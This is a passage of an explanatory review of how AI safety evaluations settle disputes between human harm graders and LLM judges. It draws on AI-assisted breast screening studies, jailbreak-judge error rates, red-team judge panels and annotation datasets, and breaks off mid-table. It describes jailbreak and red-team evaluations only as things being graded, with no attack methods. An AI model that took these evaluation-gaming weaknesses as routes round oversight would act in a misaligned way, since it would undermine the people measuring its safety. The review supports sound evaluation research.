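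A Scottish team instead used the AI to check cases that people had already cleared. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, with arbitration where needed. The software then released its result only for the 1,345 women it had flagged but routine reading had not recalled. Human reviewers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found.

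Arbitrators had already cleared four of the 11 women. The same kind of evidence therefore led to a different decision once there was a second, independent flag. The routine readers had cleared the other seven women without a dispute, so no arbitrator would have seen their images.

The extra reviews were efficient. Reviewers read about 122 flagged cases for each of the 11 additional cancers, compared with about 950 if they had picked at random from the roughly 10,400 women whom routine reading had cleared. In 63% of cases, the review took half a minute or less. Reviewers dismissed 1,290 flags, just over half because the area looked the same as on earlier images and another 30% because it looked benign. The study does not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the dismissed flags were correct.

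De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the AI to save work. In one version, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. This would have cut human readings by 37% and still found all 106 of the routine cancers. When this version was combined with the extra check, the saving was up to 31% and cancer detection rose by 10.4%. The combination suits grading well, since most outputs are harmless and most of the work is confirming that. But these savings were simulated, and readers who know a machine will back them up might read less carefully.

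### Dismissing the machine and deferring to it

A person who works with an AI reader can trust it too little or too much. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence of too little trust. In this Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Any case that at least one of them flagged then went to a consensus discussion.

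| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled after discussion | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel recalled a woman three times as often when the lone flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI. It still found 19 cancers among the AI's lone flags, compared with 9 among a similar number of lone flags from radiologists, so the AI's flags contained at least twice as many cancers. These counts are better evidence that the panel was mistaken than the higher cancer rate among the AI's recalls, because a panel that accepts only the most obvious flags will always find cancer in a higher share of them. AuntMinnie's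 *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* says an analysis of interval cancers is still to come, which will give a clearer picture of how many more cancers the panel dismissed.

Panels that undervalue the AI can still benefit from it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports as the trial's main result that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

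*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a French experiment in which the second reader saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision alone. The experiment used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read first, and four other radiologists read second. At random, the second readers were either told whether the first reader was a person or an AI, or not told.

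Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when an AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and second readers corrected only some of them. But among first readings of equal correctness, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to second readers scrutinizing the AI more closely. The AI's mistakes may instead have been easier to see, since second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but 21% of those over benign masses. Scrutiny probably still played some part, because second readers corrected 19.1% of first readings when they knew who had made them and 13.6% when they did not.

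Second readers also dismissed 13 flags that had correctly marked a cancer, all of them made by the AI rather than a radiologist.

The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems (Imaging Technology News, 2023). In screening, it seems to do the most harm when the AI flags nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British readers as they judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The team deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

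On the cancers the AI missed, the readers relied on its failure to flag anything, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second, which suggests a less thorough search. The readers resisted the AI's false alarms, and on those cases their specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it.

Every reader did the rounds in the same order, so readers could have caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms simply because they had become stricter by the second round. The eye movements count against this explanation because they changed only when the AI was wrong, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The AI was wrong in nearly half the cases, far more often than in practice, so the experiment shows how people react to AI errors but not how many cancers they would miss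 in a year. AI can help when it is mostly right. RSNA (2025), the North American society of radiologists, describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which AI support improved detection overall.

People seem to treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In the English records that Cooper and colleagues analysed, second readers tended to copy a colleague's recall but were little influenced by a pass. Readers in several of these studies doubted an AI's flags, and those in the eye-tracking study relied on its passes. A grader who sees "harmless" from an LLM judge beside the polite note to the gym may skim the ten earlier messages that explain the note. Hiding the judge's verdict from the grader prevents this. To make arbitrators less likely to dismiss correct flags, a lab can also hide from them which of the two grades came from the judge.

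### LLM judges against human labels

When a human and an AI system both judge harm, how well the pairing works depends on the AI system, and published error rates vary widely. In one of the better results, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared GPT-4 with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses and found that they agreed on 92. GPT-4 missed 13.2% of the harmful responses and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, which works out to 5 of 38 and 3 of 62. Its labels would have given a harm rate of 36%, compared with the experts' 38%. A simple keyword search missed the same share of harmful responses but wrongly flagged 33 harmless ones, for a harm rate of 66%.

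In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses, each labeled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained specifically to grade responses for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. The majority human label was "harmful" for 45% of the responses. The rates below follow from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

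| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Resulting harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 3% |

The trained classifier flagged too much and the general models flagged too little, so the harm rate for the same responses ranged from 3% to 53%. The comparison favours the classifier, because its makers built this collection to validate it. Gao also did not tune the prompts for the three general models, which are much weaker than the models leading labs use as judges. Their failures show how much a careless choice of judge can change the measured harm rate, but are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform.

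Gao recommends multiplying the reported harm rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For the classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Phi-3.5-mini, it gives 29%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 36%, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful cases the judge missed. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for both false alarms and misses.

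False alarms were the main problem in the largest of these audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety* by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026). The team attacked four openly available models and had people label 6,642 of the responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other automated judges then graded a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average did only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

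The HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, but in the audit its accuracy fell as low as 45% for one model's responses. This is probably because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another judge had flagged. That selection leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would pass, so a larger share of the remaining cases are ones that mislead judges. Their near-chance figure therefore applies to the difficult part of an evaluation and would be too pessimistic for the whole. It also doesn't measure how much harm the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses that judge had passed.

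In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful, a classifier with the HarmBench error rates from Gao's test would flag 49 harmful outputs and 152 harmless ones. The reported harm rate would be 20%, when the true rate was 5%. About a quarter of the flags would be correct, close to the 22% in the audit.

AI judges also often disagree with human annotators about which of two responses is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models judge 2,303 pairs of responses and compared their choices with the majority choice of three trained annotators. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, but it varied by subject. Every model was below 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. Repeating the comparisons under settings meant to give identical answers changed up to 5.7% of one judge's verdicts, although the overall scores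 of the models being judged moved by less than a percentage point.

The annotators had a detailed rubric and training that the judges lacked, which probably explains some of the gap. The judges also date from 2024, but newer models have not obviously solved the problem. The three in Hossain and colleagues' 2026 study also averaged 71% on safety comparisons.

### Panels of judges

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges from different companies rate the response harmful. The team chose this rule because a single judge counts too many attacks as successful. The team also kept every judge's vote so that others can apply a different rule. An earlier panel of three judges worked badly because one of them confirmed nearly everything it was given.

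A strict panel removes false alarms but misses more real successes. It reviews only the responses that a first automated scorer has flagged as possible successes, so it never sees the ones the scorer didn't flag. The panels in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study matched or nearly matched the best single judge in agreement with people, which is useful when a lab doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

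But judges share errors, as Kohli's nine models did. For some requests in Schwinn and colleagues' audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and the human labels consistently contradicted them. The team also measured a judge's accuracy on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. It typically fell from a little over 50% to 30% or less, whereas it would not have fallen if the judges' errors were independent.

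### When a judge can read first

A judge that seldom disagrees with the human grader is not necessarily a good one. The table below uses the same 1,000 outputs and human grader as the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It pairs this grader with either a similar person or one of Gao's judges, and assumes that their errors are independent.

| Paired with | Disputed outputs | Harmful outputs that both pass |
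|---|---|---|
| A similar person | 106 | 2.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 195 | 0.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 176 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 8.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B causes the fewest disputes because it passes almost everything and the human grader usually does too, but it also misses the most harm. The HarmBench classifier nearly doubles the arbitrator's work but misses almost no harm. If people will review the first reader's flags, a lab should prefer a judge that flags too much, provided its arbitrators can handle the extra work, because false alarms take time to review but misses make the results less accurate.

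An AI judge is suitable for the first reading if it misses no more harmful outputs than a human grader would, on outputs from the same kind of model and test. To check this, people have to label a random sample that includes outputs the judge passed, because labeling only the outputs it flagged would show its false alarms but not its misses. The sample also needs enough harmful outputs to estimate the miss rate precisely. GPT-4 missed 5 of 38, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. A separate difficulty is that a single fixed label is a poor test when reasonable people would label an output differently.

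The lab then has to repeat the check whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the type of model under test. Screening programmes have had the same problem. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) report that current images at two London services differed from the older images used to set the AI's threshold, so the team had to monitor recall rates and adjust the threshold. An editorial that Hall quotes recommends regular local tests for this reason.

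Even a judge that passes these tests should not decide which outputs people review twice, because the errors it shares with the grader never reach arbitration. In the French experiment, neither reader had marked 32 of the 45 cancers missed in the final decisions. Second readers caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, although they kept 303 of the 316 that the first reader had found. Deference may explain part of this, but some cases are hard for everyone. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations that left the AI uncertain.

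A flag can also be wrong when both readers agree on it. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 1,116 cases, and the programme confirmed cancer in 198 (18%). A lab that treats agreement between grader and judge as final will count every shared false alarm in its harm rate.

Even with an AI judge, people therefore still need to recheck a random sample of the outputs on which the judge and the original grader agreed, along with the disputed ones, without being told which are which. Someone other than the original grader should do this, and should see the full conversation even if the judge was given only the last message.

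## Studies of outputs on which reasonable graders differ

Rereading an output settles a dispute only if one of the original grades was a mistake, so a lab needs some idea of why its graders disagreed before it decides how to handle disputed outputs.

### Four causes of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreements about safety labels into three types. Some annotators misunderstand or misapply the task, some interpret loose policy wording differently, and some hold different values. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a vague definition of what graders should look for from missing context about the item. Together, the two papers suggest four causes of disagreement, which the examples from earlier sections can illustrate.

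| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One grader overlooks the sentence about which car locks are weak | Pointing out the sentence |
| Missing information | One grader reads only the polite note to the gym | Showing both graders the whole conversation |
| A gap in the rubric | The rubric has no rule on information that is common knowledge | A new rule |
| Different values or experience | Both graders understand the shopkeeper story, but only one finds it acceptable | A decision about whose view should count |

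The last two causes are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and making it precise would require choosing between competing ideas of equality. A lab that fills a gap in its rubric may therefore be settling a dispute about values without noticing.

### Repeated grades and written reasons

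Labs can estimate how many disagreements are slips by having graders judge some outputs twice. Suppose each grader has a settled view of every output but records the opposite by mistake 5% of the time. The grader's first and second grades will then differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the repeated outputs. Two graders with identical views would also disagree 9.5% of the time, so if two real graders disagree on 20% of outputs, slips can't be the whole explanation.

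Let w be the rate at which graders disagree with themselves and D the rate at which they disagree with each other. Graders whose settled views match will disagree with probability w, and graders whose views differ will disagree with probability 1 − w. The share of outputs on which their settled views differ is therefore

d = (D − w) / (1 − 2w)

which is about 13% in this example. The estimate will be too high if graders remember their first answers, since they will then repeat their slips. Someone who sees only the last message of a conversation will also probably give the same grade twice, so repetition can't separate missing information from a difference in values. A lab could test for that by supplying the rest of the conversation and asking again.

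Written reasons can show more directly why graders disagree. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues had 637 annotators each judge about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images. The annotators said whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and rated how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also add comments, and left 5,372.

One annotator commented on an image that contained red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". Two people could disagree about that image only because one of them had recognised the paint. Other annotators gave distorted faces or a mismatch between the prompt and the image as reasons for finding an image harmful, so their ratings partly measured image quality. In the two harm ratings, annotators consistently thought an image would harm others more than it harmed them. Many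 rubrics don't specify who might be harmed, so two people with the same opinion may answer "Is this harmful?" differently because one is thinking of themselves and the other of a stranger.

The comments are a poor guide to how common each reason is. Annotators commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated. A third of the annotators wrote no comments, and the 90 who wrote more than 20 each produced over a third of the total. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count moral themes in the comments, but it was unreliable. On a test set, it found only 20% of the texts that human annotators had marked as about "purity" (a theme related to disgust), and only 31% of its purity labels were correct.

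Oesterling and colleagues object more generally to written reasons because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. This matters less if the lab can check the reason. If a grader cites the sentence about car locks, the lab can look it up, whether or not that sentence prompted the grade.

### What 112 graders show that two cannot

DICES, a public dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, gives an idea of what a lab would see if it used far more graders. Crowdworkers held 350 conversations on sensitive topics with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. A separate group of annotators checked the chatbot's responses for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and increased polarisation. If an annotator found any of the five, the conversation counts as unsafe for that annotator.

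In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used ratings from 112 annotators who each judged every conversation. (Oesterling and colleagues count 123 in the same dataset.) They scored each conversation by the share of annotators who called it unsafe, then measured how closely the ratings of individuals and smaller groups matched that score. The median annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the score, and the middle half of annotators ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. The average of three random annotators' ratings reached 0.72. The average ratings of two random halves of the panel had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

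These results fit a standard formula. If any two annotators have an average correlation of r, then the average of k annotators has the following correlation with the average of a very large panel:

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Setting r to 0.25 gives 0.50 for one annotator and 0.71 for three, close to the observed values. The same formula gives 0.63 for two graders, and a lab would need 13 to reach 0.9. Two graders and an arbitrator are therefore a weak way to find out what people in general think of a contested response.

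The 0.95 shows that a conversation that splits one large panel will probably split the next, but it doesn't prove that annotators have stable differences of opinion. Averaging 56 people cancels out random slips, so we'd see much the same figure if everyone held the same view and made more mistakes on harder conversations. A better test is whether the same people keep dissenting on the same kinds of conversation.

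There is some evidence that safety ratings differ between demographic groups. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of DICES by Prabhakaran and colleagues, in which white men were more likely than others to rate conversations safe. Weidinger and colleagues, who developed a red-teaming method called STAR, also found differences between members of the group under attack and outsiders. But demographic categories explain only part of the variation. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each annotator agreed with GPT-4, and this often varied as much within groups defined by race and gender as across the whole panel. However, the groups were too small to rule out meaningful differences between them.

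When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. Current models may be better at predicting how different groups would react, but a lab would have to test them against real annotators before using them in place of such a panel.

GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the panel average, which was higher than the correlation for about four-fifths of individual annotators. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for advice and received an innocuous answer, such as a recommendation to communicate honestly. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot either made a biased statement that annotators didn't consider harmful, such as a positive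 stereotype, or responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

The annotators and GPT-4 seem to have followed different rules about whether a chatbot may give personal advice and whether it must object to hateful remarks, since random mistakes would not cluster like this. The full instructions given to the DICES annotators are unpublished, so we can't tell whether the rubric left these questions open or the annotators overrode it.

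### Inferring each grader's rules

Oesterling and colleagues tried to recover such rules from the labels alone. A language model first records what each DICES conversation contains, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot, without judging whether it is harmful. For each annotator, the method then searches for a short list of feature combinations that best reproduces that person's labels. A conversation is predicted "unsafe" if it contains any combination on the list, and "safe" otherwise. Since every list uses the same features, the team could compare each annotator's list with one derived from safety experts' labels.

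The method worked reasonably well in tests with language models as annotators. The team told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected that difference. For five models without such instructions, the rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of new labels. These tests don't show how well the method works with human annotators, who may be less consistent.

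On DICES, the team found three ways in which annotators departed from the experts:

- Some flagged conversations in which the user was harmful and the chatbot responded safely, although the task was to judge only the chatbot.
- Others flagged responses that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- A third pattern was to flag follow-up questions about a harmful topic, perhaps because they invite the user to continue.

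Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the policy. That is plausible, but a lab can't determine the cause from the rules alone. An annotator who flags every conversation with a hateful user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot should never stay friendly with such a person. The lab would still have to ask, but it could use the method to decide which annotators to ask, and about what, without having everyone explain every label.

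The team also inferred rules for whole demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Such examples are suggestive, but with only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of features, some group rules will fit by chance. The team checked that each group's distinctive rules identified conversations on which groups disagreed, but it apparently used the same conversations it had derived the rules from.

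### Marking every defensible answer

A grader who finds an output borderline usually still has to choose between "harmful" and "harmless". Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice. They propose that graders instead mark every answer they could reasonably defend, and they call the marked answers a response set. For the question "Is this harmful?", the response set can be Yes, No, or both.

Forcing graders to choose Yes or No loses information that no later analysis can restore. For example, if graders who consider both answers defensible pick Yes half the time, their votes can't be distinguished from those of graders who consider only one answer defensible.

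| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would mark only Yes | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Would mark only No | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Would mark both | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Answer Yes under forced choice | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Consider Yes defensible | 35% | 50% | 70% |

All three panels give the same forced-choice result. In the first, a minority firmly believes the response is harmful. In the third, nobody is sure it is harmful, but most people think one could reasonably call it harmful. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that graders have instructions for what to do when more than one answer seems right.

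The lost information can lead a lab to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose that graders consider 10 of 100 outputs clearly harmful and 70 clearly harmless, and would mark both Yes and No for the other 20. When they have to choose one answer, they give those 20 the benefit of the doubt and answer No. Judge A also answers No for the 20, and would mark only No even if it could mark both. Judge B would mark both, but answers Yes when it has to choose.

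| Outputs out of 100 | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes under forced choice | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Yes considered defensible | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In a standard validation, judge A matches people on all 100 outputs and judge B on 80, so the lab would choose A. If the lab then used A to find everything that could reasonably count as harmful, it would find 10 of the 30 such outputs, while B would have found all of them. The lab would report a harm rate of 10% when, by its own definition, the rate should be 30%.

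A lab that counts only clear-cut harm should report 10%, and it could get that figure from either judge by counting only the outputs for which the judge marks only "Yes". Forced choice is a problem because it lets the habits of graders and judges determine the definition of harm. The definition can matter a great deal, as it did for the "sensitive" responses in the Southeast Asian dataset described earlier.

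Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. In the published version of the paper, they report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement on the toxicity task, while Mistral Small, the best judge by response sets, ranked seventh.

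These results depend on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the team collected response sets from the models but had to simulate them for the human annotators. They assumed that some share of the people who answered No, which they called β, would also have accepted Yes, and tried values of β within the range they had estimated for the models. If y is the share of people who answer Yes under forced choice, the share who consider Yes defensible is then

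y + β(1 − y)

With y at 35% and β at 30%, this gives about 55%. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choice could mislead a lab, but nobody yet knows how far β is from zero for real harm graders.

The formula uses the same β for every item in a task, but real doubts would cluster on a few borderline outputs. If 5% of grades were Yes and β were only 10%, the formula would give 14.5%, mostly because a constant β implies that a tenth of the graders who passed a plain refusal could also defend calling it harmful. For the toxicity task, the team also chose comments on which people had disagreed, so the judges' ranking may be less likely to reverse in an ordinary evaluation, where most outputs are easy to grade.

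The practical advice is more reliable than the exact figures. The simplest fix is to add a "Maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the example of 100 outputs, the lab could then report 10% as clearly harmful and 20% as arguable. If it already has forced choices, it can collect response sets for a small sample and use them to estimate how graders choose when in doubt. This is more work for graders, though, and some may use "Maybe" to avoid thinking hard about an output.

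### One label or a distribution of grades

Researchers disagree about how to handle the disputes that remain. Some want to keep the whole distribution of grades, because a majority vote discards minority opinions. Others argue that a lab needs one label per output to act on its results, and that a written policy can supply that label.

Röttger and colleagues' *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a view that someone else has set out. Röttger and colleagues argue that anyone who builds a dataset should choose one openly. The choice also affects how to interpret agreement. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined, so their low kappa may partly reflect real differences in people's ideas of harm. The same kappa under a detailed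 rubric would suggest that graders were misapplying the rubric or that it had gaps.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right way to handle disagreement among graders depends on the task. Tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, are at one end of their scale, and disagreement on them is noise that the researcher should remove. Tasks that draw on people's own beliefs and backgrounds, such as identifying sexist language, are at the other end, and disagreement on them is part of the result. Guidelines can define the tasks in between well but still leave some room for reasonable disagreement.

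Harm judgments range from largely subjective to largely factual. How insulting a joke is depends largely on who hears it, but a weapon recipe that a chemist knows would work is harmful even if most graders call it harmless.

DICES provides some support for the claim that majority voting erases minority views. For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identify conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Keeping the full distribution of labels does not solve this by itself. Suppose that 10 of 100 graders belong to the group that a joke targets. Nine of them flag it, as do 18 of the other 90. The total is 27%, the same as if 27 graders of all backgrounds had flagged it for no shared reason. To tell these cases apart, the lab has to keep each grader's labels together with whatever relevant background the grader has agreed to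 share.

A minority opinion can be a mistake rather than a neglected perspective. Some of the dissenting annotators in DICES had apparently judged the user instead of the chatbot. Kraus and Kroll likewise criticize proposals to keep every label, since some disagreement is always error.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a conversation flagted under any group's rules counts as unsafe. This applies the either-positive rule to groups instead of readers, and it will raise the harm rate with every group the lab adds. The inferred rules can only change a conversation's label from safe to unsafe, so they can't represent a group that finds the majority too strict, for example because outsiders mistake its slang for abuse.

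The argument for a single label is strongest when a lab must act on each output. A filter must either block a response or let it through, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar responses alike. A release decision, however, concerns the whole model, so a lab can average the votes across all outputs and set a limit on that average without giving any output a final label.

The choice also changes the harm rate. If each of 100 outputs would be flagged by 30% of suitable graders, averaging many votes gives a harm rate of 30%, while a majority vote of a large panel gives 0%. With two graders and an arbitrator drawn at random, the earlier formula gives 0.3² × (3 − 0.6), or about 22%. Under this procedure, the label on any one output depends largely on which graders happen to be drawn. The first two graders would both pass about 49 of the 100 outputs, so the disagreement over those outputs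 would go undetected.

A detailed policy reduces this element of luck. If the rubric states that clearly labelled fiction passes, a grader who flags the shopkeeper story has made a mistake, whatever they think of it. People may still disagree about the values involved, but those who wrote the rubric have already decided which view applies, so high agreement among graders shows only that they followed the rubric.

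Kraus and Kroll describe a project that classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers achieved the high agreement they aimed for, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime action series, and few viewers would have agreed with that. Kraus and Kroll conclude that subjective tasks should rely on concepts people already understand instead of exhaustive definitions. This makes sense for research into what viewers find violent, but it would be poor advice for testing whether a model obeys a published rule on weapons, where a grader's personal sense of danger is irrelevant.

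Prescriptive grading is therefore better for determining whether a model broke a stated policy, especially when facts or expert knowledge can settle most disputes. Descriptive grading is better for learning how people will receive a model's outputs, such as whether they will find a joke demeaning or a piece of advice intrusive, and it needs a panel that includes the people most likely to be affected. A lab that wants to answer both questions should ask them separately. A grader could then record that the shopkeeper story complies with the policy but is offensive to them. If many graders gave both answers, the lab would have a reason to reconsider its rule on fiction, which it would not learn from compliance grades alone.

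## Published reports of how evaluation teams settle disputed grades

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes the fullest early protocol for settling disputes between harm graders. Paid red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break one rule of its safety policy. Other people then graded the conversations in three steps.

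1. Two annotators each read the conversation and choose one of four answers: the chatbot definitely broke the rule, probably broke it, probably didn't, or definitely didn't. Each also writes a short explanation.
2. If the two answers are two or more steps apart, the conversation goes to an arbitrator who has not seen it before.
3. The arbitrator reads the conversation and both explanations, answers the same question and writes an explanation too.

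On this scale, answers at least two steps apart always fall on opposite sides of the line between "broke" and "didn't break". "Probably broke" and "probably didn't" also fall on opposite sides, but they never reach the arbitrator because they are only one step apart. Mild disagreements may well be the most common kind, as they were among the students in Ferrao and colleagues' study. A lab that reports a harm rate would still need a rule for settling them, and Weidinger and colleagues don't give one. They also keep the arbitrator's rating alongside the first two but don't explain how to combine the three into one label.

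Annotation and arbitration together took 1,622 hours, or less than 12 minutes per conversation. Conversations averaged 16 turns and each had at least two readers, so a reading took under six minutes on average. The team paid people for their time so that nobody gained by rushing.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 after the team merged its points into two labels. If raters had mostly disagreed about "definitely" versus "probably", merging would have raised agreement, so many of the disputes must have been about whether the chatbot broke the rule at all.

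Judging by the written explanations, the shopkeeper story would have been a typical dispute. Some annotators thought that a story containing harmful stereotypes promoted them, while others thought it only described them. They also disagreed about disclaimers, and about conversations in which the chatbot first kept to the rule and later gave in, because some blamed the attacker for tricking it.

Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each annotator and then tried to clarify what a term covered, such as what it means to "promote" a stereotype or whether bull riding is a dangerous activity. Weidinger and colleagues compare them to a judge writing a verdict. But the team describes no way for one arbitrator's ruling to guide the next, as precedent does in court, so two arbitrators could have given "promote" different meanings. The instructions also promised arbitrators that the annotators would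 never learn of their decision. That may have made it easier for arbitrators to be honest, but annotators got no feedback on the cases they had found hardest.

Weidinger and colleagues praise the arbitrators' reasoning but did not test whether arbitration made the labels more accurate. They could have sent some disputes to two arbitrators, or compared the arbitrators' answers with those of a larger panel. They also don't report how many conversations went to arbitration, so we can't calculate how much it changed the harm rate.

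### Graders from the group under attack

When a red-teamer tried to make the chatbot attack a particular group, such as Black women, the *STAR* team normally chose annotators and arbitrators from that group. Medical professionals and fact-checkers graded conversations in their own fields. To see whether the matching mattered, the team also gave some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes to people outside the targeted group.

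Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for annotators outside the group. The gap on stereotypes (44% versus 41%) was small enough to be chance. For the two rules combined, the results table gives 45% and 39%. The paper's text gives the outsiders' combined figure as 30%, which must be a mistake, since they flagged 41% under each rule separately. The table's 39% is also slightly too low to be consistent with those rates.

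Only 17% of these conversations went to both insiders and outsiders, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations each group received. The explanations suggest that the gap was at least partly real. Insiders were more likely to flag indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes, whereas outsiders seemed more likely to flag a chatbot that did not challenge a user's bigoted remark. The two groups objected to different things, so calling one stricter would be too simple.

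The choice of arbitrator is partly a choice of policy. If two insiders disagree and a third decides, the label reflects a view from within the group, and an outsider might decide differently without misreading anything. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to judge it. This is reasonable for hate speech but doesn't help with instructions for making a weapon.

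### Four harm rates from one set of grades

A Microsoft team studying harms to disabled people gave its disputed grades to someone without the relevant personal experience (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026, *DisaBench*). Many of these harms involve no offensive language. Examples include telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg is done, and answering someone who is afraid to leave the house with a full list of what could go wrong outside.

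Three models each answered 175 prompts, producing 525 responses. Two of four annotators with experience of disability labelled each response as harmful or safe, without knowing which model had written it. The two labels differed for 143 responses (27%). Kappa averaged 0.31 and fell to 0.09 for responses that might express pity, which disabled people themselves disagree about. A fifth rater, who had experience in red teaming but not of disability, decided the disputed cases and labelled 57 of them harmful.

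Kim and colleagues report the harm rate with and without these decisions, and their counts also give the rates under the two simplest rules.

| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses | Responses counted | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 67 | 525 | 12.8% |
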